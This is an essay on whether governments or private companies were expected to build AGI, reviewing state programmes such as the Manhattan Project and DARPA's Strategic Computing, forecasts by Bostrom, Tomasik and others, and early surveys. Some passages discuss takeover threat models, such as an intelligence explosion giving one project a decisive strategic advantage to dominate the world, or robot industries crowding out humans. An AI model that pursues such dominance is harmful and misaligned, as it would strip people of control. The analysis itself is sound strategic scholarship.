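# Who Was Expected to Build AGI: Early Forecasts of Government Projects and the Lead Taken by Private Companies

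## The question and the state programmes that shaped expectations

Before 2015, several writers on advanced artificial intelligence expected a government, most likely through its military, to build the first machine with general human-level ability. Some also expected that government to seize the work of anyone else who came close. As of December 2026, however, private companies make the strongest AI models, and governments buy from these companies, supervise them and set terms for them.

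Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do virtually all the cognitive work a human can. Superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains. Many early writers linked the two through an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in machine intelligence caused by AI systems improving AI systems. They cared so much about who would reach AGI first because a lead of a few months might then grow into an enormous one. A national project is a programme that a government funds and directs to build AGI, on the model of the Manhattan Project. Nationalisation means that a government takes ownership or direct control of a private company or project.

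People still dispute whether any current system counts as AGI. It is possible to study who is building it without settling that dispute, because one can ask at any date who trains the most capable models. By that measure, companies now lead.

Two forecasts are easily confused. The state-built forecast was that a government or military programme would create AGI first. The state-takeover forecast was that governments would let private projects run, then seize them once they came close. Years of company leadership are strong evidence against the state-built forecast, but they cannot refute it while AGI may still lie ahead. They are much weaker evidence against the state-takeover forecast, which is consistent with companies leading as long as AGI looks distant. The situation in 2026 roughly fits that forecast. It would be refuted if a company were widely agreed to have AGI and the government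 had still not taken over.

### The Manhattan Project, Apollo and ARPANET

Forecasters who expected a government project could reason from real programmes, most obviously the one that built the atomic bomb. In 1939 some scientists, worried that Germany might be building an atomic weapon, urged the United States to speed up its own research. President Roosevelt secretly gave the project tentative approval in January 1942 and final approval that December. The Army Corps of Engineers ran it, with a design laboratory at Los Alamos, uranium enrichment at Oak Ridge and plutonium production at Hanford. The Corps funded both fuels at once because nobody knew how well either production method would work. In July 1945 the project tested a plutonium bomb.

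The Manhattan Project cost $2.2 billion, or about $22 billion in 2008 dollars, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009). An early estimate had been about $148 million for 1942 to 1944. In its peak year the project accounted for 1% of federal spending and 0.4% of GDP. Congress funded it without knowing its purpose. General Leslie Groves, who managed the project, later wrote that the Secretary of War discouraged members from asking questions or visiting the sites. In February 1944 congressional leaders gave the War Department what amounted to a blank cheque while they "remained completely in the dark".

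So a government can spend on that scale in secret and go from final approval to a working weapon in under three years. It is less clear whether a government could get AGI the same way. To assess whether the United States could repeat the feat for energy technology, the Congressional Research Service compared the programmes on funding, perceived threat, clarity of goal and who the customer was. The bomb project did well on all four, with one goal and one customer, the government. AGI fits the last two badly. A test can show whether a bomb works, but people still disagree about what would count as AGI. Nearly everybody is also a potential customer for cognitive work, which puts AGI closer to energy, where success depends on whether private buyers want the product. Those buyers give private investors a reason to fund development too. The threat criterion carries over much better, since fear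 of a rival state led the US government to act in 1942 and could do so again.

Apollo is the peacetime counterpart to the atomic bomb project. Congress did not fund it until 1961, after the Soviet Union had put the first human in space. Between fiscal 1960 and 1973 it cost $19.4 billion, or about $98 billion in 2008 dollars. In its peak year it took 2.2% of federal spending and 0.4% of GDP, the same share of GDP as the bomb project. Spending then fell about as quickly as it had risen. American crews landed on the Moon six times. A forecaster could reasonably conclude that a rival's public success will unlock huge sums without a war, and expect an equivalent success in AI to do the same. But the government was the only customer for Apollo, as it was for the bomb, so the programme is a poor guide to a race in which companies have their own reasons to compete.

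ARPANET, the computer network that grew into the internet, resembles AI more closely but gives less support to the forecast that governments would build AGI. The Pentagon's research agency, then ARPA and now DARPA, wanted its scattered research centres to share computers and software instead of each rebuilding the same programs, according to *A History of the ARPANET* (1981), which the network's main contractor, Bolt Beranek and Newman, wrote for the agency. The popular story that the Pentagon wanted a network able to survive a nuclear war comes from earlier work by the engineer Paul Baran, according to *ARPAnet and nuclear survivability* (2009), a mailing-list message by Vint Cerf, who helped design the internet's protocols.

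Contractors built the ARPANET. ARPA sought bids for the switching computers in 1968, Bolt Beranek and Newman won, and the first message went from UCLA to the Stanford Research Institute in October 1969. In 1975 the agency transferred the network to the Defense Communications Agency, and the same firm stayed on. DARPA's *ARPANET* (2025) covers the history up to the arrival of commercial services. Government rules had kept commercial email off the public backbone, the high-capacity lines at the network's core. In 1988 Cerf got permission to connect one commercial service, MCI Mail, which went live in 1989. Other providers followed, and in 1995 the National Science Foundation shut down its backbone.

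Someone reasoning from ARPANET would have predicted public money at the start and companies later, which is roughly what happened in AI. ARPANET is weaker evidence about whether a government would take over AI. The state gave up control of the network when a market formed, but nobody in 1989 thought of email as a danger to national security, so we can learn little from ARPANET about what a state does with a technology it considers dangerous.

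### Japan's Fifth Generation project

Governments had also tried to build machine intelligence directly. In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) launched the Fifth Generation Computer project after three years of planning and well over a hundred committee meetings. The project was named as the successor to four generations of hardware, which ran from vacuum tubes to very large integrated circuits. According to a summary by Koichi Furukawa of Keio University, relayed in *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary* (Kahaner, 1993), the computers would run many processors in parallel and solve problems by drawing inferences from a store of knowledge, with a logic programming language joining the hardware to the software. MITI's planners aimed for a thousand processors and between 100 million and one billion logical inferences a second, where an inference is a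 single step such as "if these facts hold, that one follows".

MITI paid about 54 billion yen for the Fifth Generation project over eleven years. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) converts this to $416.54 million. A new institute in Tokyo, ICOT, led the work with researchers on loan from computer companies. ICOT's own account, *General Report of the FGCS Follow-on Project* (Uchida, 1994), reports that the institute had 90 of these researchers in fiscal 1991 and that another 500 people worked for subcontractors.

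ICOT did build its machines. The IPSJ Computer Museum's *Start of the 5th Generation Computer Project for Knowledge-Based Information Processing* lists five models, one with 512 processors and another with 256, and describes the system as the fastest and largest of its kind in the world. A program for proving mathematical theorems sped up almost in proportion to the number of processors, and a later version settled some open problems in quasigroup theory, a branch of algebra. Another program used the penal code and past rulings to work out the possible judgments in a criminal case.

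The Fifth Generation project gave industry very little it could sell. Uchida reports that a committee convened by MITI rated the results highly as academic work but found them too far from the market's needs for companies to commercialise within a few years. Tech Monitor reported when the project closed that most of the companies involved had built one-off prototypes and never put them into production. The major software ran only on ICOT's special machines, so the institute spent two more years, at 1.3 billion yen a year, moving it to ordinary Unix computers. A June 1992 New York Times story, reproduced in Watkins's *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*, blamed the speed of change in the industry, saying that a path that had looked wise in 1982 was at odds with where computing had gone by 1992. Kazuhiro Fuchi, the project's head, told the paper that critics now attacked the project "because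 we have failed to achieve such grand goals".

How badly the project failed depends on how it is judged. Nakamura and Shibuya (1996), in *Japan's technology policy*, argue that industrial competitiveness was never the goal and that MITI meant to fund basic research for the benefit of the whole world. Furukawa's summary partly supports this, since it describes a deliberate move away from catching up with foreign technology. In his *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project* (1992), the German computer scientist Wolfgang Bibel judged that the economic impact so far was probably close to zero, but he thought this the wrong test for basic research, which might bring huge benefits in the long run. *Evaluation of the FGCS Project* is harsher, arguing that MITI forced the work into a framework meant for industrial development, even though nobody can fix the phases, milestones and hardware for ten years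 of basic research in advance.

That criticism applies to AGI with some force. A ministry had committed itself to one approach on a ten-year timetable, and the rest of the field moved on. But the project is weak evidence that governments could not build AGI. It had under $40 million a year and aimed at knowledge processing, not the whole of human cognition. Bibel complained that the public had mistaken a vision for the project's final targets. The project also relied on explicit logic run on purpose-built machines, whereas the leading models of 2026 learn from enormous quantities of data.

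### The Strategic Computing Initiative

The Japanese project frightened Americans well before its results disappointed Japan, and DARPA announced a ten-year effort of its own partly in response. DARPA's plan, *Strategic Computing* (1983), was bolder about the goal. It promised computers with human-like abilities to plan and reason, which would also see and understand speech. Three military applications would drive the research: a self-driving vehicle, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots and a battle management system for aircraft-carrier groups. DARPA expected to spend about $600 million in the first five years, beginning with $50 million in fiscal 1984. Industry would build the applications from university research.

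The historians Alex Roland and Philip Shiman followed the programme to its end in *Strategic Computing* (2002). DARPA commissioned their study and later withdrew funding. They never got full access to its records, but they interviewed most of the key participants. They put total spending from 1983 to 1993 at $1,000,417,775.68.

Robert Kahn, who conceived the programme, pictured it as a pyramid, with shared tools and networks at the bottom, then chips, new parallel computers and AI software above them. He expected advances in each layer to support the next until they produced machine intelligence, and he wanted to fund the base and see what became possible. His boss, Robert Cooper, had to sell the programme to Congress and insisted on named applications with dates. The published plan included both approaches without reconciling them. Kahn and Cooper left within months of each other in 1985,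 as did Lynn Conway, whose job had been to turn their ideas into a working plan. Roland and Shiman count at least eight attempts to impose a management scheme, none of which lasted long. Budget cuts in 1986 and 1987 spared President Reagan's missile defence programme and so fell harder on the programmes around it.

The AI layer failed first. Expert systems, programs that store a specialist's knowledge as rules, worked when engineers built each one for a single job, but nobody managed to build the general-purpose version the plan relied on. Vision software could not reliably interpret camera data. DARPA cancelled both the self-driving vehicle and the pilot's assistant. Other parts did well. Speech recognition and language understanding met or beat the goals of 1983, and the navy got two useful planning systems. A logistics program called DART reportedly repaid everything the initiative had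 spent on AI through its use in the 1991 Gulf War. By then DARPA had shifted its attention to raw computing speed, and hardly anyone noticed when the programme closed on 30 June 1993. Roland and Shiman conclude that it never achieved the machine intelligence it had promised, but they think it probably spent its money as well as most government research does.

DARPA's Strategic Computing came nearest of all these programmes to a national project for AGI, so its failure should weigh most with anyone who expected a government to get there first. DARPA had talented people, a good record and a master plan, but the plan failed because each part depended on others that did not yet exist. Roland and Shiman recommend that research this basic develop a broad range of capabilities and leave others to combine them. A defender of the forecast that a state would build AGI can fairly reply that nobody had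 tried at the proper scale. The Manhattan Project averaged about $4 billion a year in 2008 dollars, while Strategic Computing averaged $100 million a year in the dollars of its day, and no enemy frightened Congress enough to protect even that. But the defender must then explain why a government that had let a programme of this size lapse would return to the same goal with well over ten times the money.

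## The case that governments would build AGI or seize it

Some writers thought a government would return to machine intelligence and spend far more on it than DARPA had in the 1980s. They usually gave fear of another government as the motive. Once AI could settle the balance of power, they reasoned, no major state would leave it to anyone else. Some therefore predicted that governments would build AGI, some that governments would seize it, and several predicted both. Many also expected states to race one another and find it very hard to stop.

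### National brain-building programmes

The computer scientist Hugo de Garis made one of the clearest forecasts that governments would build AGI. In *The Artilect War* (2008), he predicted rival national institutions for building brains, equivalent to NASA and the European Space Agency. He was directing an artificial-brain project at Xiamen University in China that year. "Artilect", short for "artificial intellect", was his term for a machine with mental capacities trillions of trillions of times the human level.

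He expected China to overtake the United States as the dominant power of the century and the hostility between them to grow. He thought neither defence ministry would then risk letting the other get ahead in designing intelligent robot soldiers, so both would back ever smarter machines even as much of the public came to fear them. He thought the economic pressure to keep going would be enormous and the military pressure greater still. This forecast can't be judged yet, because he placed the crisis in the second half of the century. But he also assumed, by extrapolation, that handheld devices would store one bit on each atom by about 2020, and nobody has built one.

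De Garis also expected brain-building to become the world's largest industry, with household robots among its products, and he imagined frightened opponents assassinating the chief executives of brain-building firms. He never specified whether a ministry or a company would finish the first artilect. His own project had 3 million renminbi for four years, a little over $400,000 at the time and far less than NASA's budget.

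The essayist Brian Tomasik made a more general case in *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race* (2013). He gave governments "a decent chance" of building AGI first, and thought that by the time any company came close, the US military might already be ahead in secret. When he first posted the essay on the forum LessWrong in December 2013, he offered little evidence of government competence beyond DARPA's funding of a lot of public AI research. One commenter there asked whether governments had ever been good at innovative software, since they seemed to struggle with simple websites. Another answered that ARPA had invented the internet and that the National Security Agency (NSA) had been ahead of everyone else in cryptography.

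By February 2016, when Tomasik last revised the essay, he had added a paragraph that looks like a reply to those readers. He conceded that the US government as a whole is slow and incompetent with computers, but said the NSA and DARPA were on the cutting edge. He also cited the Manhattan Project, the space race and ARPANET to show that the government has a strong record when it really tries. That list is selective, since it leaves out Strategic Computing, and it credits the government with ARPANET, which contractors built.

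The best evidence that a government could secretly take the lead in AGI comes from cryptography. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, described the example in chapter 5 of his influential book *Superintelligence* (2014). Academics published two of the central ideas of public-key cryptography, which lets people communicate securely without first sharing a secret key, in 1976 and 1978. British government cryptographers had known both since the early 1970s. So a state agency can be years ahead of published research in a field that depends mainly on ideas, and outsiders may not find out for a long time. But a few mathematicians could do that work with almost no equipment. The example would apply to AGI only if AGI also depended on a few ideas and not on large amounts of equipment, which are much harder to hide.

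Tomasik's readers also argued about talent. One thought governments would attract the best people because they are the richest organisations in the world. Another replied that most top engineers would rather earn $150,000 at Google, doing something they thought good for the world, than $200,000 from a government doing harm. Someone then suggested that governments could hire private contractors. That is sensible, but it undercuts much of the forecast that governments would build AGI, since a company would then be building it with public money.

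A later reply in the thread avoids the problem of talent altogether. It grants that companies can sometimes develop technology more cheaply than governments, and proposes that governments would forbid private work on AGI, much as they stop private sellers from dealing in advanced weapons. A government would not have to be better than Google at writing software if it had made Google's project illegal. This seems to me—

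with one reservation—the best version of the state-built forecast. The reservation is about timing, because the ban has to arrive before a company finishes, and the person who posted the reply admitted that fast-moving companies might outrun it.

Nanotechnology was a contemporary example of how a state treats an unproven technology with military uses. Tomasik cites a talk by Jürgen Altmann, who estimated that defence received $460 million of the $1.554 billion in the US federal nanotechnology programme in 2008. Altmann also estimated that the United States was spending four to ten times as much on military nanotechnology research as the rest of the world. The Pentagon funded the field early and generously, but over two thirds of the federal money went to non-defence work.

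### Why states were expected to race

De Garis pictured a competition over robot soldiers, but other writers thought the military stakes lay elsewhere. In *Arms control and intelligence explosions*, Shulman (2009), who worked at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a research group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, asked how the case of software as capable as skilled humans would differ from the history of nuclear weapons. Tomasik lists Stuart Armstrong as a co-author of the paper, and Shulman and Armstrong published an outline of a longer version in 2011.

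Shulman and Armstrong (2011) doubted that drones and similar weapons would upset the balance between leading militaries, because a state that lagged slightly could still deter attack with older weapons, including nuclear ones. They worried about the speed of research, because a state might launch "an AI Manhattan Project" to get a few months or years of sole access to advanced systems, then use those systems to start an intelligence explosion. A rival only months behind could end up many generations behind in technology, and the leader might then be able to disarm it safely, even of its nuclear weapons.

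Gaps of that length have been normal. Shulman and Armstrong point out that the first five nuclear powers tested their first bombs in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964, even though Soviet spies had penetrated the Manhattan Project and Britain had taken part in it. In his chapter 5, Bostrom compares six technologies that the Cold War powers considered strategic, from the fission bomb to missiles with several independently aimed warheads, and finds that the leader was ahead of its nearest follower by roughly 49, 36, 4, 1, 4 and 60 months.

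Bostrom also gave an example of how such a lead could grow. In it, a project needs nine months to go from human-level AI to AI that contributes more to its own improvement than everyone else does, and three more months to reach superintelligence. A rival on the same schedule that starts six months later reaches the point of self-driven improvement only in month fifteen, three months after the leader has superintelligence. Bostrom called the result a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let one project dominate the world. Officials who believed in such an intelligence explosion would have good reason to treat a six-month lag as an emergency. But the numbers are hypothetical, and the urgency disappears if AI systems speed up research only modestly.

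In a footnote to *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers described a discussion with cadets and staff at the West Point Military Academy about whether the US government might try to prevent the creation of human-level AI or its more capable successors. They agreed that it would not, since holding back would only make it more likely that a foreign power got there first. Chalmers added that one might expect an arms race once people understood the possible consequences. The discussion is limited evidence for a government project, because it was informal and the participants did not set policy. They also predicted only that the government would not stop AI, which is compatible with leaving companies to develop it.

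John McGinnis, a law professor, argued in *Accelerating AI* (2010) that an agreement to give up or regulate AI-driven weapons would meet the same "insuperable obstacles" as nuclear disarmament. Such weapons give a state strength and prestige, and he thought no international institution could verify that states had stopped making them. Tomasik found some support for this view in the work of Ted Greenwood, who concluded in 1986 that no arms agreement had ever held back a technology that the United States both wanted and was able to develop while the agreement lasted. Greenwood later gave more credit to the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, but he thought even this had stopped one use of a known technology, not the technology's development.

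The Baruch Plan of 1946 is the most discouraging example for international control, because the United States was offering to give up an actual monopoly. Under the plan, an international agency would have taken control of nuclear technology and of uranium and thorium mining, and the permanent members of the UN Security Council would have lost their vetoes on nuclear matters. Bostrom writes in chapter 5 of *Superintelligence* that Stalin refused because the other members could easily outvote the Soviet Union. He adds that the United States had hidden the bomb project from the Soviet Union while the two were allies against Germany, though it worked with Britain and Canada.

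The economist James Miller illustrated the problem with fictional speeches by an American president, which he took from his book *Singularity Rising* and posted in reply to Tomasik. In one, the president sees little hope of spying on a Chinese AI programme that employs only twenty software engineers. He considers mutual monitoring but rejects it, because each side would show inspectors a fake programme and continue the real one in secret. The two states are in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by cheating whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither cheated. If twenty people are enough, however, it is hard to see why a government would have any advantage over a company, or how it would find the company in time to stop it.

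Shulman and Armstrong were less pessimistic than McGinnis. They thought states had more to gain from an agreement on AI than from one on nuclear weapons. Deterrence lets states live with another nuclear power, but merely developing AI capable of an intelligence explosion could expose every state to an accident or to domination by the winner. They also thought an AI agreement would be harder to enforce. Nuclear weapons need rare materials and large equipment, while they believed AI research needed only skilled people and computers, so inspectors would have to watch scientists and machines throughout a country. Punishment might also fail, since a state that cheated and set off an intelligence explosion could ignore sanctions. They suggested that early AI systems might eventually make enforcement feasible.

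Mark Gubrud, writing about nanotechnology and AI in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), also expected dangerous arms races but thought they could be stopped. He wanted states to give up some sovereignty, accept intrusive inspections and cooperate militarily until they in effect had a single system of international security. Tomasik pointed to existing bans on biological weapons, chemical weapons and blinding lasers. Of the writers usually grouped here, only McGinnis held that states could not agree. The others thought agreement would be difficult, which leaves more room for policy.

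None of this shows that the racers must be states. In 2011, a commenter on Shulman and Armstrong's outline asked whether a corporate arms race also deserved consideration, and mentioned IBM. The outline describes a mathematical model in which the risk of catastrophe depends on the number of competitors, the role of luck in development times, how much speed a competitor can gain by cutting safety, and how much each competitor cares about safety. These variables apply equally to companies and governments. The argument for a race between states needs the further claim that governments would take AI out of private hands.

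### From scientific alarm to nationalisation

Bostrom argued in chapter 5 of *Superintelligence* that governments would probably try to nationalise any project on their territory that they thought was close to a takeoff, his word for the rapid climb from human-level AI to superintelligence. He imagined that prestigious scientists would come to believe that superintelligence may be just around the corner, and that the major intelligence agencies would then start to monitor the people who seemed to be working on it. Any project that showed enough progress "could then be promptly nationalized". Other writers added that a state which entered late could outspend everyone.

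The case depends on scientists raising the alarm before the takeoff, and on officials hearing it. In 2014, Bostrom thought intelligence agencies were not looking hard for promising AI projects, presumably because almost nobody saw any prospect of imminent superintelligence. He gave several reasons this might not change. A breakthrough in AI could come with little warning. The subject might gain a reputation for hype, as it had in the two "AI winters", when interest and funding collapsed. Companies might lobby against talk of danger, and academics might band together to protect their field. He did not rule out a total intelligence failure, particularly if the breakthrough came soon.

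Officials also have to be persuaded, and Bostrom recalled how much effort it took to start the Manhattan Project. The physicist Leó Szilárd got Eugene Wigner to help him persuade Albert Einstein to sign a letter to President Roosevelt, who remained sceptical even after the project had reached full scale.

For surveillance to work, agencies must be able to find the leading projects and tell how close each one is to a takeoff. Bostrom thought AI research was hard to monitor in general but expected that a state could track the few best-resourced projects. Judging their progress is harder, because an agency could read every email at a company and still not know whether its latest system was near a takeoff or just a good product. Bostrom's trigger is "sufficient progress", and he gives no test for it.

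Seizure depends on several conditions that Bostrom mostly does not discuss. The government must have the legal power and political will to take a company's project, and it must prefer ownership to less drastic forms of control. The researchers must also keep working afterward. Bostrom gives a motive, the extreme importance of superintelligence for national security, but does not explain how the handover would work. He also mentions that governments might regulate or outlaw civilian work in sensitive areas, and that a powerful state might steal a foreign project, bribe or kidnap its staff, or destroy it.

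A little earlier in the chapter, he distinguishes between the people who build a system and the people who control it, who need not be the same. Scientists and engineers built the atomic bomb, but the US military controlled it under the government's direction. Similarly, a government could control AGI while a company's engineers kept building it and shareholders kept owning the company, so nationalisation would be only one way for a government to gain control.

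Tomasik was blunter about seizure. He thought militaries would have to be "very naive" to let private AI research go on indefinitely, and he expected the US military to confiscate the leading project at some point. In the 2013 version, he named Google or Goldman Sachs as the target. By 2016 he had replaced Goldman Sachs with Facebook. The change does not affect his argument, but it shows how unclear it was in 2013 which sort of company would matter.

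Other close readers of Bostrom found the prediction plausible. Several commented on *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), Katja Grace's post on this chapter for her online reading group. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who doubted that a small group could gain a decisive strategic advantage, thought an economically dominant firm was much more likely to have its assets confiscated by force than to start stealing the world's resources. Another reader observed that a government can nationalise the most successful projects more easily than it can ban all projects, since successful ones hire well-known experts and go to conferences. A third suspected that states might only be pretending to be indifferent. These were opinions, and nobody in the discussion offered a historical case of a state seizing a software company.

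### Altman's remark about government money

Sam Altman, who went on to run OpenAI, also lent support to the idea that governments would outspend everyone. In a later revision of the essay, Tomasik cited him as agreeing that governments would probably dominate AI development in the long run. Altman wrote the remark in 2015, two years after Tomasik's forecast. *Sam Altman's 2015 Blog Posts Machine Intelligence Parts 1 & 2*, a forum post that reprints it, notes that it predates OpenAI.

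The remark is an aside in Altman's *Machine intelligence, part 2*, which argues for regulating superhuman machine intelligence. He proposed that companies periodically show regulators what their systems could do without revealing how, and added in brackets that once governments got serious, they "are likely to out-resource any private company". Elsewhere in the post he wrote that US companies would probably be involved in some way, and he doubted that a little regulation would cancel their "huge head start and density of talent". Tomasik's summary goes further than the post, because Altman predicted that governments could spend more than companies, not that they would win.

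Governments can win by outspending companies only if money can buy a lead quickly and researchers will work for the state. The argument that they would do so also fits poorly with the argument that they would seize a project. Governments have most reason to seize a project if a takeoff would be fast, because a few months' delay could then be fatal, but a fast takeoff leaves no time to appropriate money, hire people and catch up. If progress is slow, a late government programme has a chance, but a company's lead is also less alarming. A state that has seized the leading project does not need to outspend it. Outspending and seizure are better understood as alternative routes to government control, the first suited to slow progress and the second to fast.

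Altman also mentioned as a precedent that governments had already classified privately developed knowledge that carried a risk of mass death. He thought the best-known example was SILEX, a laser process for enriching uranium. Classification lets a state restrict what a company may publish, sell or share without buying the company or running its laboratory. A government worried about AGI could start with classification, a possibility left out of forecasts that covered only nationalisation.

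The takeover argument depends on several steps all happening, so its overall probability is lower than that of any single step. Suppose there is an 80% chance that governments become alarmed in time, an 80% chance that their surveillance succeeds if they do, and an 80% chance that they decide to act if it succeeds. The chance of a takeover is then about 51%. These figures are only illustrative, but they show how someone could find each step very likely and still think a takeover is about as likely as not.

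### Tomasik's exceptions

Tomasik named three ways private AI research might escape nationalisation, all of them already in the 2013 forum version. AI might improve so suddenly that nobody realised what was coming. The developers might stay hidden long enough, though he thought this would get harder as government surveillance improved. Or they might move to a "safe haven" country where no government could take them over, though he suspected other countries would prevent this, just as they try to suppress terrorism abroad.

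A sudden takeoff would leave too little time for scientists' alarm to prompt a government response, a hidden project would escape surveillance, and a project in a safe haven would be protected from seizure. These are reasonable exceptions, but in each one the government either fails to see a project or cannot reach it. A commenter in 2013 suggested that governments might instead overlook the technology's potential until it was too late, since most of them were still noticing the internet. This is close to Tomasik's sudden takeoff, except that governments would be late because of their officials' inattention, not the speed of the technology.

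The list omits a government that sees the project, could take it and decides not to. It might want the tax revenue, expect a seizure to drive away the researchers, or think that a company under contract would serve it better than a ministry. This omission matters because, since 2013, the companies with the strongest models have not hidden, and the leading American ones have not fled to a safe haven. Their progress has been fast, but it has taken place over years and in public. Either the US government is still waiting for a stronger signal, or one of the steps in the takeover argument is weaker than Tomasik thought, most likely the assumption that a government would seize the project.

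In the 2016 version, however, he concludes that it is reasonably likely that governments would ultimately control AI development, "or at least partner closely with Google". Close partnership is a much weaker prediction than confiscation by the military, because a company can partner with a government for decades and keep its shareholders, its chief executive and its other customers.

### Carrigan's objection

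In *Nick Bostrom's curiously exaggerated expectations of government regulation of AI*, published in June 2023, the sociologist Mark Carrigan called Bostrom's passage politically naive. Companies had by then released capable chatbots to the public. His main complaint was that Bostrom assumed technology firms were not already closely tied to the national security apparatus. The objection is serious, though Carrigan gave it only one sentence.

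In Bostrom's sequence, the state starts out with little connection to the projects. Its agencies have to notice them, watch them from outside and then intervene. If the leading firms already sell to the military, hold classified contracts and employ former officials, agencies can skip much of this and ask the firms directly. The government may also get most of what it wants from the technology without a takeover, which reduces the motive for seizure.

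Carrigan is a little unfair to Bostrom's text. Bostrom wrote that intelligence agencies did not seem to be looking hard for AI projects that might lead to superintelligence. The agencies could still have had plenty of other business with technology firms, and he may have thought those ties irrelevant to a danger that nobody in government was taking seriously. The ties were not always friendly, either. In 2015 Altman complained that the US government had "broken all trust with the tech community" over the previous couple of years, and he thought regulation would need a new agency for that reason.

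Existing ties could also make a takeover easier, because the government would already have cleared staff inside the company, know its security arrangements and pay some of its bills. So Carrigan's objection does not refute the prediction that a state would insist on control once it believed a company was close to superintelligence. But it seriously weakens the claim that a private project would run without government involvement until a sudden takeover.

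Without that break, the state-takeover forecast becomes harder to test. Observers could agree on whether and when a company was nationalised, but if state control grew through contracts, security rules and access agreements, they could disagree about who was in charge. Tomasik's looser version, which also counts close partnership, would hold under almost any outcome.

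## Forecasts that pointed to companies and small groups

Before 2015, plenty of people who thought seriously about AGI expected someone other than a government to build it. Some expected companies to do it first, and others expected a few gifted, little-known researchers to. The few polls on the question are small. The most direct one comes from Oxford, and Nick Bostrom, who later predicted that governments would nationalise promising projects, helped run it.

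### The Oxford poll of 2011

In *Machine Intelligence Survey*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2011) surveyed people at a conference on machine intelligence in January 2011 and received 35 responses, a response rate of about 41%. They asked each person for the probability that each type of organisation would be the first to develop human-level machine intelligence, by which they meant much the same as AGI. The options were industry, academia, the military or government, a small independent group or individual, an open-source project, and other.

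Respondents rated industry, academia and the military as the most likely to build AGI, with no statistically significant difference among the three. They generally rated small groups and open-source projects as less likely. Under "other", they suggested the finance industry and a narrow AI project that produced AGI by accident.

The poll had 35 answers, too few to rank the three leading options, so the lack of a significant difference does not mean that they were equal. But the probabilities had to add up to 100%, so if the three were roughly level, none can have had much more than a third. In that case, the participants as a group thought it about twice as likely that somebody other than a government would build AGI first. Philosophers, AI researchers, computer scientists and the other participants gave similar answers about who would build it, with no detectable difference between professions.

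One participant noted that government and military AI draws on industry and academia. The next sentence of the report adds that breakthroughs there would presumably be "rapidly converted into state-controlled projects if they appeared of strategic interest". The wording doesn't make clear whether this was the participant's view or Sandberg and Bostrom's, though Bostrom made much the same argument in his 2014 book. Participants were estimating who would develop the machine, so the poll measures support for the forecast that a state would build it but provides almost no evidence about the forecast that a state would take it over. Someone who put 60% on industry could also have expected the government to seize the project soon afterward.

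Sandberg and Bostrom told readers to take the results "with a large grain of salt". Their poll was informal, the group was self-selected, few people replied, some had come in visiting groups that presumably shared views, and the questionnaire was crude. Their only conclusion about who would build AGI was that a large organisation was more likely than a small project. The answers support that conclusion, but it does not distinguish companies from governments, since both can be large organisations.

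### What AGI researchers thought in 2009

Two years earlier, *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) had reported a survey of 21 people at AGI-09, a conference in Washington for researchers trying to build AGI. Respondents were asked how likely a bad outcome for humanity would be if the first AGI to pass the Turing test, by conversing well enough to pass as a person, came from the US military, a for-profit company or an open-source project. They were not asked who would build it first.

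The specialists' opinions "diverged wildly". Four people put the chance of a bad outcome above 60% whoever built the machine. Only four gave the same figure for all three builders. The rest thought the builder mattered but disagreed about which one was the most dangerous. Some worried mainly about the AGI itself, and others about what the people in control of it might do. The specialists therefore did not agree on whether a military project would be worse or better than a commercial one.

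The Oxford poll gives weaker evidence of the same pattern. After correcting for multiple comparisons, Sandberg and Bostrom found only three significant correlations. One was between expecting an open-source project to build AGI and expecting an extremely good outcome, but none was between expecting the military to build it and expecting a bad outcome. Both samples were too small to detect a modest relationship.

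The AGI-09 answers about money bear more directly on whether a government would win. Goertzel and colleagues asked people to imagine $100 billion a year going into AGI research, which in 2009 only a government could plausibly have spent. Because of a typo, some were asked about $1 billion instead. Most did not think the money would help much. According to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*, a web page by a group that collects evidence on AI forecasts, the predicted dates moved by only a few years. Several respondents thought heavy funding would slow the field because scholars would turn to making money and to administration. Many thought AGI needed theoretical breakthroughs from a few dedicated people. Several advised spreading modest sums across many approaches instead of running a "Manhattan Project" for one, and several observed that well-funded efforts tied to a single paradigm, such as Japan's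 Fifth Generation project, had failed before.

These doubts undercut the forecast that governments would win by outspending everyone. Goertzel and colleagues considered them sincere, since the respondents would have received the money. That is fair, but sincere people can still be biased. AI Impacts suspects that people who attend such a conference are unusually optimistic about how soon AGI will come, and anyone who thinks AGI is a few good ideas away will see little use for $100 billion. Eleven of the 21 were academics, six of them PhD students, and only two were researchers at major corporations, so few of them can have seen what a very large budget does to a research programme.

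### Joy's contrast with the bomb

A forecast that companies would lead had already reached a wide audience in April 2000, when *Wired* magazine published the essay *Why the future doesn't need us* by Bill Joy, the chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems. Joy (2000) warned about genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics, in which he included machines as intelligent as people. He thought such machines might be possible by 2030.

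Joy compared these with the nuclear, biological and chemical weapons of the 20th century, which he wrote were largely military and "developed in government laboratories". The new technologies had clear commercial uses and were being developed "almost exclusively by corporate enterprises". Joy was describing research in 2000 and did not predict who would finish it, but he gave a reason to expect the pattern to last. Nuclear technology divided fairly cleanly into civilian and military uses, so a state could do the military research at a place such as Los Alamos and keep the results secret for as long as possible. The new technologies did not divide this way, and he found it hard to imagine pursuing them only in national laboratories, given their potential market value.

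Joy had already seen in 2000 that private demand weakens the analogy with the Manhattan Project. The builders of the bomb were at war with an implacable enemy, but he thought that even without such an enemy, habit, desire, the economic system and a competitive need to know would drive people to race.

Joy quoted a similar scenario from *Robot*, a book by Hans Moravec, a leading robotics researcher at Carnegie Mellon University. Moravec imagined robotic industries competing for matter, energy and space until ordinary people could no longer afford to live. In the passage, government collects taxes and might support people on the proceeds of robot labour. Elsewhere in the book, it passes laws requiring the robot industries to be "nice", but it does not build the robots itself.

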